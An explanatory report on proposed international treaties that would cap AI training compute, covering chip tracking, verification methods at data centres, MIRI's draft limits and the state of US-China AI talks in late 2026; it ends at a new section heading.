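# AI treaties that limit large training runs and leave small-scale use unverified

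## What the treaty would limit and what it would leave alone

A threshold agreement is a proposed kind of international treaty that would restrict training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated amount of computation and leave smaller activity free or lightly regulated. Its supporters worry mainly about the most capable general-purpose models, which they think could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify compliance. The proposals rely largely on controlling the specialised chips needed for AI training, and four name a numerical limit.

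No such treaty exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement includes this understanding. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

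### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which are set during training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines training as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability.

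Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of a model's training. The parameters start as random values. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word (a "token"), and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

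Post-training is any later training that changes a model's parameters. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. Under the MIRI draft, post-training also includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty came into force. This would prevent anyone from resuming an old model's pre-training under the rules for new models.

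Inference is the use of a trained model. A user sends a question, and the chips compute an answer without changing the model's parameters.

Pre-training needs far more chips in one place than inference does. A single chip would take too long to process trillions of tokens, so the developer spreads the text over thousands of chips. After each step, the chips have to combine their adjustments to keep the copies of the model from drifting apart, which means moving enormous amounts of data between them many times an hour. Fast cables over short distances make that practical, so developers put the chips in one building or on one campus. Inference has no such requirement, because one person's answer does not depend on another's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a large model runs on perhaps a few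 dozen chips, and small models run on one. Post-training lies between the two. A large reinforcement learning run can fill a data centre, but the paper also notes that post-training that uses little compute can change a model's behaviour considerably and make it less safe.

A company that serves millions of users needs thousands of chips for inference, and such a service is about as visible as a training run. The difficulty is in detecting a single copy running on a modest machine.

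Who can run that copy depends on where the weights are. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, it can refuse a request or close an account. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, and nobody can recall them. Unlike a chip, which is unavailable to others while one person is using it, a file of weights is easy to copy, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Sastry and colleagues give the earlier example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using the AI models already released, and would limit only large modifications to them.

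### Counting computation

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two relate as distance does to speed:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

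Engineers use a rule of thumb that pre-training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP. The computation used for training would be enough to produce about 45 billion such answers.

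Chips differ in speed, so proposals convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that runs at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Precision is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster at lower precision, so a developer might switch to shorter numbers and claim a smaller run. Scher and colleagues therefore count the operations actually done or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

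A limit on computation is a substitute for the limit its supporters really want, which is on dangerous capabilities. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit the capabilities of the finished model, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, whereas the amount of computation can be calculated from the training plan. The substitute is reasonable to the extent that models trained with more computation have consistently turned out more capable. It becomes less reasonable over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less computation.

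### What verification means between rivals

Checks on training computation are weak even within one country, where a regulator can demand records and punish lies. The European Union's AI Act and a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) set computation thresholds, and Britain tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to verify that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has reported every run.

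Verification is harder between states, because the government that hands over the records may itself be cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this more exact by borrowing two roles from computer security. A Prover, such as a government answering for the companies on its territory, declares what its chips have been doing. A Verifier then tries to establish that the declared activities took place as described and followed the rules, and that there were no undeclared activities in data centres it knows about or in hidden ones. If both are true, the Prover cannot have broken the agreement on any large scale.

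Each rival wants assurance that the other is following the rules, because limiting only itself could leave it weaker without reducing the danger much. Each also wants to reveal as little as possible, since model weights, training methods and user data are commercial and military secrets that a state will not let inspectors copy. The Verifier therefore has to learn whether the other side followed the rules without learning much else.

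### Why large training is the easiest part to check

An inspector could in principle try to monitor any of the inputs to AI: data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. Chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information and skills are in people's heads. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is the best input to monitor because inspectors can detect it in large quantities, its owner can exclude others from using it, its capacity is easy to quantify, and few firms can make it.

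Tracking AI chips would be feasible largely because so few companies supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain as of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty organisation that monitored these companies could record nearly every new AI chip where it was made and follow it to its destination.

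Chips already in use are more of a problem, though a smaller one than might be expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would still leave about a million chips, or a twentieth of the stock, unaccounted for.

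Large sites are also hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, as much as several thousand American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and satellites can spot the cooling equipment needed to remove it. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months, and by early 2025 the leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

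Finding and counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so an owner could claim that a data centre only answers questions while using it for training. MIRI's *Summary* of the technical work sets out several checks. Inspectors can require logs of what the chips did and re-run a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust. They can also detect large training runs from outside by the heavy traffic between chips and the pattern of power use. A determined state might defeat some of these methods. More ambitious methods would build the checks into the chips, but no existing version would withstand tampering by a government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts thought such methods could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought they were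 impossible.

"Easiest" is therefore a comparative claim, and the case for it does not depend on the ambitious methods. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. If they cannot tell what a known cluster is doing, they can insist that its owner switch it off, and they can easily verify that it has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback that makes known sites manageable. It may be expensive, but inspectors have no similar option for a machine they do not know about.

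### Sixteen chips

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents, the figure in the MIRI draft, and open it to inspection. This threshold is the treaty's registration size, and clusters at or below it would go unwatched. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is too much for nearly all individuals but well within the means of a small company or a university department.

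The sixteen chips have a combined peak speed of 16 × 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP would take about 632,000 seconds, a little over seven days. No real training run sustains the peak, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. The table therefore also gives times at 40% of the peak, a plausible figure, and includes a cluster of 10,000 H100s at the same efficiency for comparison.

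| Size of the run | 16 H100s at peak | 16 H100s at 40% | 10,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | half a year | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 3 days |

The efficiency matters less than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50% in their cost estimates, which would cut the five years to four. Whatever the efficiency, sixteen chips are too few for a run of the size that the largest developers undertake. In ninety days at 40% efficiency, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take sixteen of them 77 years.

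The treaty provides no way to observe what happens on sixteen chips, but limiting speed also limits size, because a very large run on them would take so long that nobody would attempt it. The protection weakens quickly for smaller runs, since anyone with half a million dollars of hardware could perform 10^23 FLOP unobserved in six months. Ten such sets working together would also finish the five-year run in six months if the connections between them did not slow the work, so the draft forbids owners to network them.

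### Three activities, one of which inspectors can check

A threshold agreement has to deal with three activities. The first is large training, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The second is small training, which includes both pre-training modest models and fine-tuning powerful ones that somebody else has released. The third is the use of public models by anyone who has the model file and enough hardware to run it. States can hope to check compliance with confidence only for large training. To do so, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments must account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something harmless. By design, this condition does not cover small-scale use, meaning training or inference on hardware below the registration size.

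Whether it is rational for a state to accept a limit on the activity it can check, while other activities go unobserved, depends on the residual risk. This is the risk that remains when every party obeys the agreement, plus the risk from undetected violations. An agreement can be easy to verify and still leave most of the danger in place. Baker and colleagues, whose proposals cover only large-scale activity, admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment.

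Supporters of threshold agreements disagree about where to set the limit. Some would monitor only the very largest runs, while others want a low limit, a register of all but the smallest clusters and a ban on some kinds of research. Critics reply that the danger comes increasingly from what people do with models that are already public, which a limit on training cannot prevent. The factual disputes are over how much harm an unmonitored user can do with a released model, whether developers would cluster just below the limit, how small a site inspectors can find, and how many years pass before a run below the limit can produce what once took a run far above it. There is also disagreement about remedies, chiefly whether a cap on the capability of released models would close the gap or only add another rule to verify. Governments have signed treaties with similar gaps before. The nuclear test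 bans of 1963 and 1974 both allowed some testing, the first because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions.

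## The case for verifying only large training runs

Supporters of a high limit want inspectors to watch only the few training runs that produce the most capable models. They expect dangerous new abilities to appear first in these runs, which few organisations can carry out. Baker and colleagues describe frontier development as industrial work that costs billions of dollars, so there are few places to inspect.

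These supporters accept that some people will train small models in secret. Members of a research group that studied a global pause on frontier training concede in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that nobody may be able to detect a cheat who trains a small model on one computer, but they argue that such a cheat could not get far. Training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. For example, 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five months to perform 10^27 FLOP. The cheat would have to keep the world convinced throughout the training run that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

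The argument is weaker if smaller training runs also become dangerous over time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more plentiful and training methods more efficient. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities, and can use them for defence, before they spread. The research group behind the pause proposal thinks a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

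### Why the inspections leave out small-scale use

Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to large-scale activity because covering smaller-scale activity would mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. They see the narrow scope as partly an advantage, since it limits the opportunity for government overreach. They also avoid defining "large-scale" by the chips of any one year, because consumer hardware may eventually match the computing power that is industrial today.

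Small violations are also harder to detect, even at a site that inspectors can enter. Most verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements. If a data centre has misreported 10% of its work, an inspector who checks twenty randomly chosen pieces has an 88% chance of finding at least one that was misreported. If it has misreported only 1%, the chance falls to 18%.

This limits which rules a treaty can usefully contain. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors might be able to verify that 90% of a frontier model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily that all of it did. A ban on specialised military models would be even harder to verify, because a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

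### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers. Each could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and using several would guard against the failure of any one.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep records of their work | Versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
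| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for it | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear |
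| National intelligence | Each state uses informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Already practised; hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think chip security features and network taps might also help verify small-scale deployment of frontier models. Both could show inspectors the code and data a chip handles. A developer could encrypt every copy of a model so that only monitored chips could decrypt it, and inspectors could then account for every use. Power sensors would probably miss a single copy because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers and interviews are also unreliable because so few people need to know about a small deployment.

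Encryption helps only while the weights remain secret. Anyone can run an open-weight model unencrypted on an unmonitored chip, so neither method would control models that have already been released.

### Inside a declared data centre

A company might declare a site with 10,000 H100s and say that it uses them only to run a chatbot. At 40% of peak speed, the site could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. If a treaty prohibited training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the company could break it by secretly using a third of the site for training for that long. Inspectors would have to rule that out without taking the model's weights or reading its users' conversations.

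Inspectors first count the chips, comparing the machines in the building with the company's declaration and with manufacturers' shipping records. Tamper-proof cameras then show whether anyone moves or rewires the machines. This requires access and staff but no new technology. It is also less sensitive than the later steps, because a data centre's location is less useful to a competitor than a model's weights. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

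**Distinguishing training from inference.** Training a large model depends on heavy traffic across the whole cluster. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the site can serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such restrictions. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference.

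The pause proposal in Mint would avoid the problem by changing the hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, some with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Owners would gradually retire the older chips. Model-specific chips already exist, but they are not very attractive to buyers while new models keep replacing old ones.

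To check a declared training run, inspectors need saved copies of the model from different stages, along with the data and code used between them. They choose some stages at random and repeat the calculations on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the declaration is true, each result should match the next saved copy. To check declared chatbot use, they regenerate a sample of the chatbot's answers.

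Much of this is still being researched. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to allow some discrepancy, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect data and code designed to fool the re-run, and clusters that rival states can jointly secure. Even a perfect re-run would confirm only the work that the company declared.

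A network tap could reveal undeclared work by intercepting the data chips send each other and the instructions they receive. A trusted computer would compare this traffic with the declared work and report only whether they matched. Engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but the strongest ones need redesigned hardware close to the chips. The central task is proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

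**Measuring power.** Inspectors can also use the site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computation it performed, then subtract the declared work to see whether any is unaccounted for. In the example, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a third of the site's capacity for ninety days, so even a rough estimate might expose it. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to detect a run that used only about 3% of capacity over the same period. If it were 10^27 FLOP, the site would need at least eight years to exceed it, even with every chip devoted to training.

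A high limit can therefore work with fairly crude instruments, although the advantage shrinks at larger sites. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would again take about 3% of the computing the site does in ninety days. Inspectors also need to know how much power the declared work should have used. Otherwise a company could claim that its software is inefficient and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues say that both the sensors and this kind of modelling still need research.

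Some treaties would permit a large run only if the finished model passed safety tests. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing might allow such tests without exposing the model's weights. Both sides supply encrypted data to a program they have examined, and the chip releases only the program's result. The UK AI Security Institute has used the feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

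Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start almost as soon as chip counts and cameras, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punishes informants. The proposals tend to include measures that are ready now. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work.

If these methods leave doubt, inspectors can still fall back on a shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine the commercial and legal resistance to a shutdown, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Undeclared sites are a separate weakness, and a cheater would choose whichever part of the system was easiest to evade.

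### What the proposals would prohibit

The four proposals with numerical limits differ widely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence for those above 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses the same two figures for training and also calls for global limits on inference compute. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has by far the lowest limits. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

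| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed | Some of the checks at declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Inspectors, cameras, chips that need a renewable licence to run |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s; licensed above 10^17 | Inspectors, approval before training, remote off switches |
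| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s; licensed above 10^18 | Cryptographic proof of training, approval before training, remote off switches |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s | Inspectors, cameras, re-running of declared work |

A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the 10,000-chip site could finish in ninety days, would therefore be illegal under the MIRI draft and the treaty proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but allowed with a licence under the other two.

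Miotti and colleagues' speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which could get there in under four months. The lower speed limit would itself prevent many of the runs that the training limit bans. Inspectors could enforce this limit largely by counting chips and checking that the owner had not linked several clusters, without having to determine what each chip was computing.

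Other proposals use a threshold to decide where scrutiny begins. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which development above a computation threshold would require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

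A conditional treaty would let a developer continue with a large model that auditors considered safe, which might make the treaty more acceptable to governments and companies. It would also be harder to apply, because inspectors would have to agree on whether a particular model was too dangerous instead of just checking that a run had stayed below a set limit. Baker and colleagues warn that existing tests of AI risks are limited, so rival states could examine the same results and disagree.

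### The state of US-China talks in late 2026

Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on verification together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn the aims of AI governance into specific claims that another country can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

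Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems suggests that most of the technical methods are still some way from providing such verification, at least between rivals.

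The U.S. and Chinese governments are discussing much less. Their talks go back to the Beijing summit of May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that both had agreed to the dialogue by September, and that the White House said it would meet by November.

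The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Neither exchange would require a government to declare its data centres or admit foreign inspectors.

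Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump spoke out against global regulation the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, the same chips that a threshold agreement would have the two countries track together. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

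Some people who want a deal doubt that it will be a treaty. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the American firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. He says there is not yet any technology that could confidently verify that China had stopped. If an agreement came about that way, negotiators would have little time for research and would have to start with inspectors, cameras and power shutoffs.

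## The case for a low limit backed by chip registration and research bans

A high limit protects people only if dangerous models need very large training runs. Scher and colleagues believe nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, so they would set the limit below the size of runs companies have already completed. Their draft treaty would also require states to register all but the smallest clusters of AI chips and stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. People could still use the models developers have already released.

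MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues kept the draft's limits in a shorter conference version from July 2026.

They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system would threaten every country wherever it was built, so they want the treaty to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore lead the treaty through an Executive Council.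 Each would hold a veto over the Coalition Technical Body, a new organisation that would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules.

### A limit below existing models

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so the prohibition would affect many organisations besides the largest AI companies.

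Researchers use "scaling laws", which are formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a larger model trained with more computation will guess the next token. MIRI gives two reasons why these formulas cannot identify a safe limit. First, nobody can reliably predict from a model's score at guessing tokens whether it will have an ability such as doing AI research. Second, the formulas assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

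MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. The analogy supports caution but does not explain why the limit should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^23 or 10^25. That figure rests on MIRI's judgement that the leading models of 2025, most of which had used far more than 10^24 FLOP, were not dangerous enough to threaten human survival. Setting the limit below what those models used would leave some margin for better training methods. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would deprive people of a great deal of useful AI.

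Existing laws use much higher thresholds than the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. A reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act identifies models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold. The reader expected politicians to find a ban at 10^24 extreme, but suspected that legislators had chosen their own thresholds for political feasibility. A member of the MIRI team agreed and said the team had focused on safety.

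Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents. The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons shows that states have accepted numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to what they propose, because it set limits below what the parties already had and required them to scrap dozens of large warships. Unlike warships, however, AI models cannot be scrapped once people have downloaded them.

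### The four numbers

The draft has three limits on the size of a training run and one on the size of an unregistered cluster.

| Limit | Rule above the limit | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP for any training run | The developer must report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | Hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |
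| 10^23 FLOP for post-training | Prohibited | It prevents large changes to powerful models that already exist |
| 10^24 FLOP for any training run | Prohibited | It is slightly below the size of near-frontier models in August 2025 |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The owner must keep the chips at a declared, monitored site | A prohibited pre-training run would take about two years on fewer chips, and few individuals own so many |

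MIRI calls the choice of limits a gamble. The world would be betting that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when the treaty begins, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods that researchers later develop illegally. The second bet is necessary because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

Another reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in little more than a day, so no government could enforce a limit low enough to prevent such training. MIRI's case therefore depends on dangerous training needing far more than 10^20 FLOP.

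The numbers are meant as a starting point for negotiators. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls them "best-guess" figures. Under the November 2025 text, the head of the Coalition Technical Body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

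### What would happen to models already released

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, many of which are open-weight, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

The draft limits any further training of a pre-treaty model to 10^23 FLOP. Without this rule, a company could add almost 10^24 FLOP to a model already trained with 10^25, which would give it a large advantage over anyone starting from scratch.

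The rule still allows a lot of fine-tuning. Anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that would cover about 17 billion tokens, or well over 100,000 books. Fine-tuning that used between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need approval.

The upper limit would also be hard to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen unregistered H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice a somewhat larger run on the same machines, so states would have to rely on informants and the threat of punishment. The claim that large modifications are preventable is more convincing for runs several times larger, which would take years on so few chips.

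Scher and colleagues can accept this gap because they mainly want to prevent the creation of superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that the models then available were not obviously capable enough to speed that up much. They also worry that criminals and terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but think humanity would probably survive such catastrophes. A government mainly concerned about terrorism might find the remaining risk much less acceptable.

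### Approval for medium-sized runs

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. They could examine the data under supervision but not take it away. The Coalition Technical Body could request saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

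The inspectors would also check the code against a list of approved techniques, which MIRI expects to consist of methods that predate the treaty. A newer method in the code would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban. The Coalition Technical Body could also test finished models. If runs of the same size began to produce more capable models, it would know that methods were still improving and could lower the limits.

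This system is stricter than the one in *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, an earlier draft with the same numerical limits. In that draft, an international agency would have reviewed each run, and the run would have been approved after thirty days unless the agency objected or asked for more time. The draft had no list of techniques and did not require separate consent from American and Chinese inspectors. The stricter system would give each government direct knowledge of the other's training, but it would also let either one block a rival's commercial project.

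The Coalition Technical Body could make exceptions to the normal limits for useful work in safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions could include runs above 10^24 FLOP under its supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

### Registering the chips

Limits on training would have little effect if owners could assemble large clusters in secret. Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to find every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, register it and place it in a declared facility. States would update the register at least every ninety days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report chips as broken and repair them later.

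Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is a compromise, since a lower one would leave less computing power unmonitored but affect more people and require inspectors to find smaller sites. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) set the limit at eight H100-equivalents, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. The published draft doubled it, though the notes allow for a return to eight. MIRI compares a cluster of sixteen to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

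An owner could not avoid registration just by dividing a cluster into separate machines. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet service. MIRI reports in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that it added a limit on the chips' total memory to discourage training across scattered sites.

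MIRI concedes that a cluster of sixteen "probably isn't reliably monitorable". An appendix to the draft also allows more time than the 120-day deadline in Article V. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters covered by the treaty would take up to two years. This timetable seems more realistic, but it would leave many small clusters unregistered for much of those two years.

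### Why the draft also restricts research

Developers can make AI more capable by using more computation or by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty limiting only computation would fail because the methods would keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To provide the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They would rather restrict the work of a limited number of researchers than watch what everyone does on their own computer.

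Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could make an established limit unsafe before anyone had time to revise it. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few specialised chips that counting chips would no longer help.

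The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop it
- ways to train such systems outside monitored sites or evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and banned work. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research, or help another country do it. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

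An earlier version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, was much broader. It restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or more efficient, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The narrower text would interfere with less science, but officials may find it hard to judge whether an idea is likely to produce a "significant" or "dramatic" improvement before anyone has tested it. A technique invented for drug discovery might also improve general-purpose models.

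### Checking what researchers do

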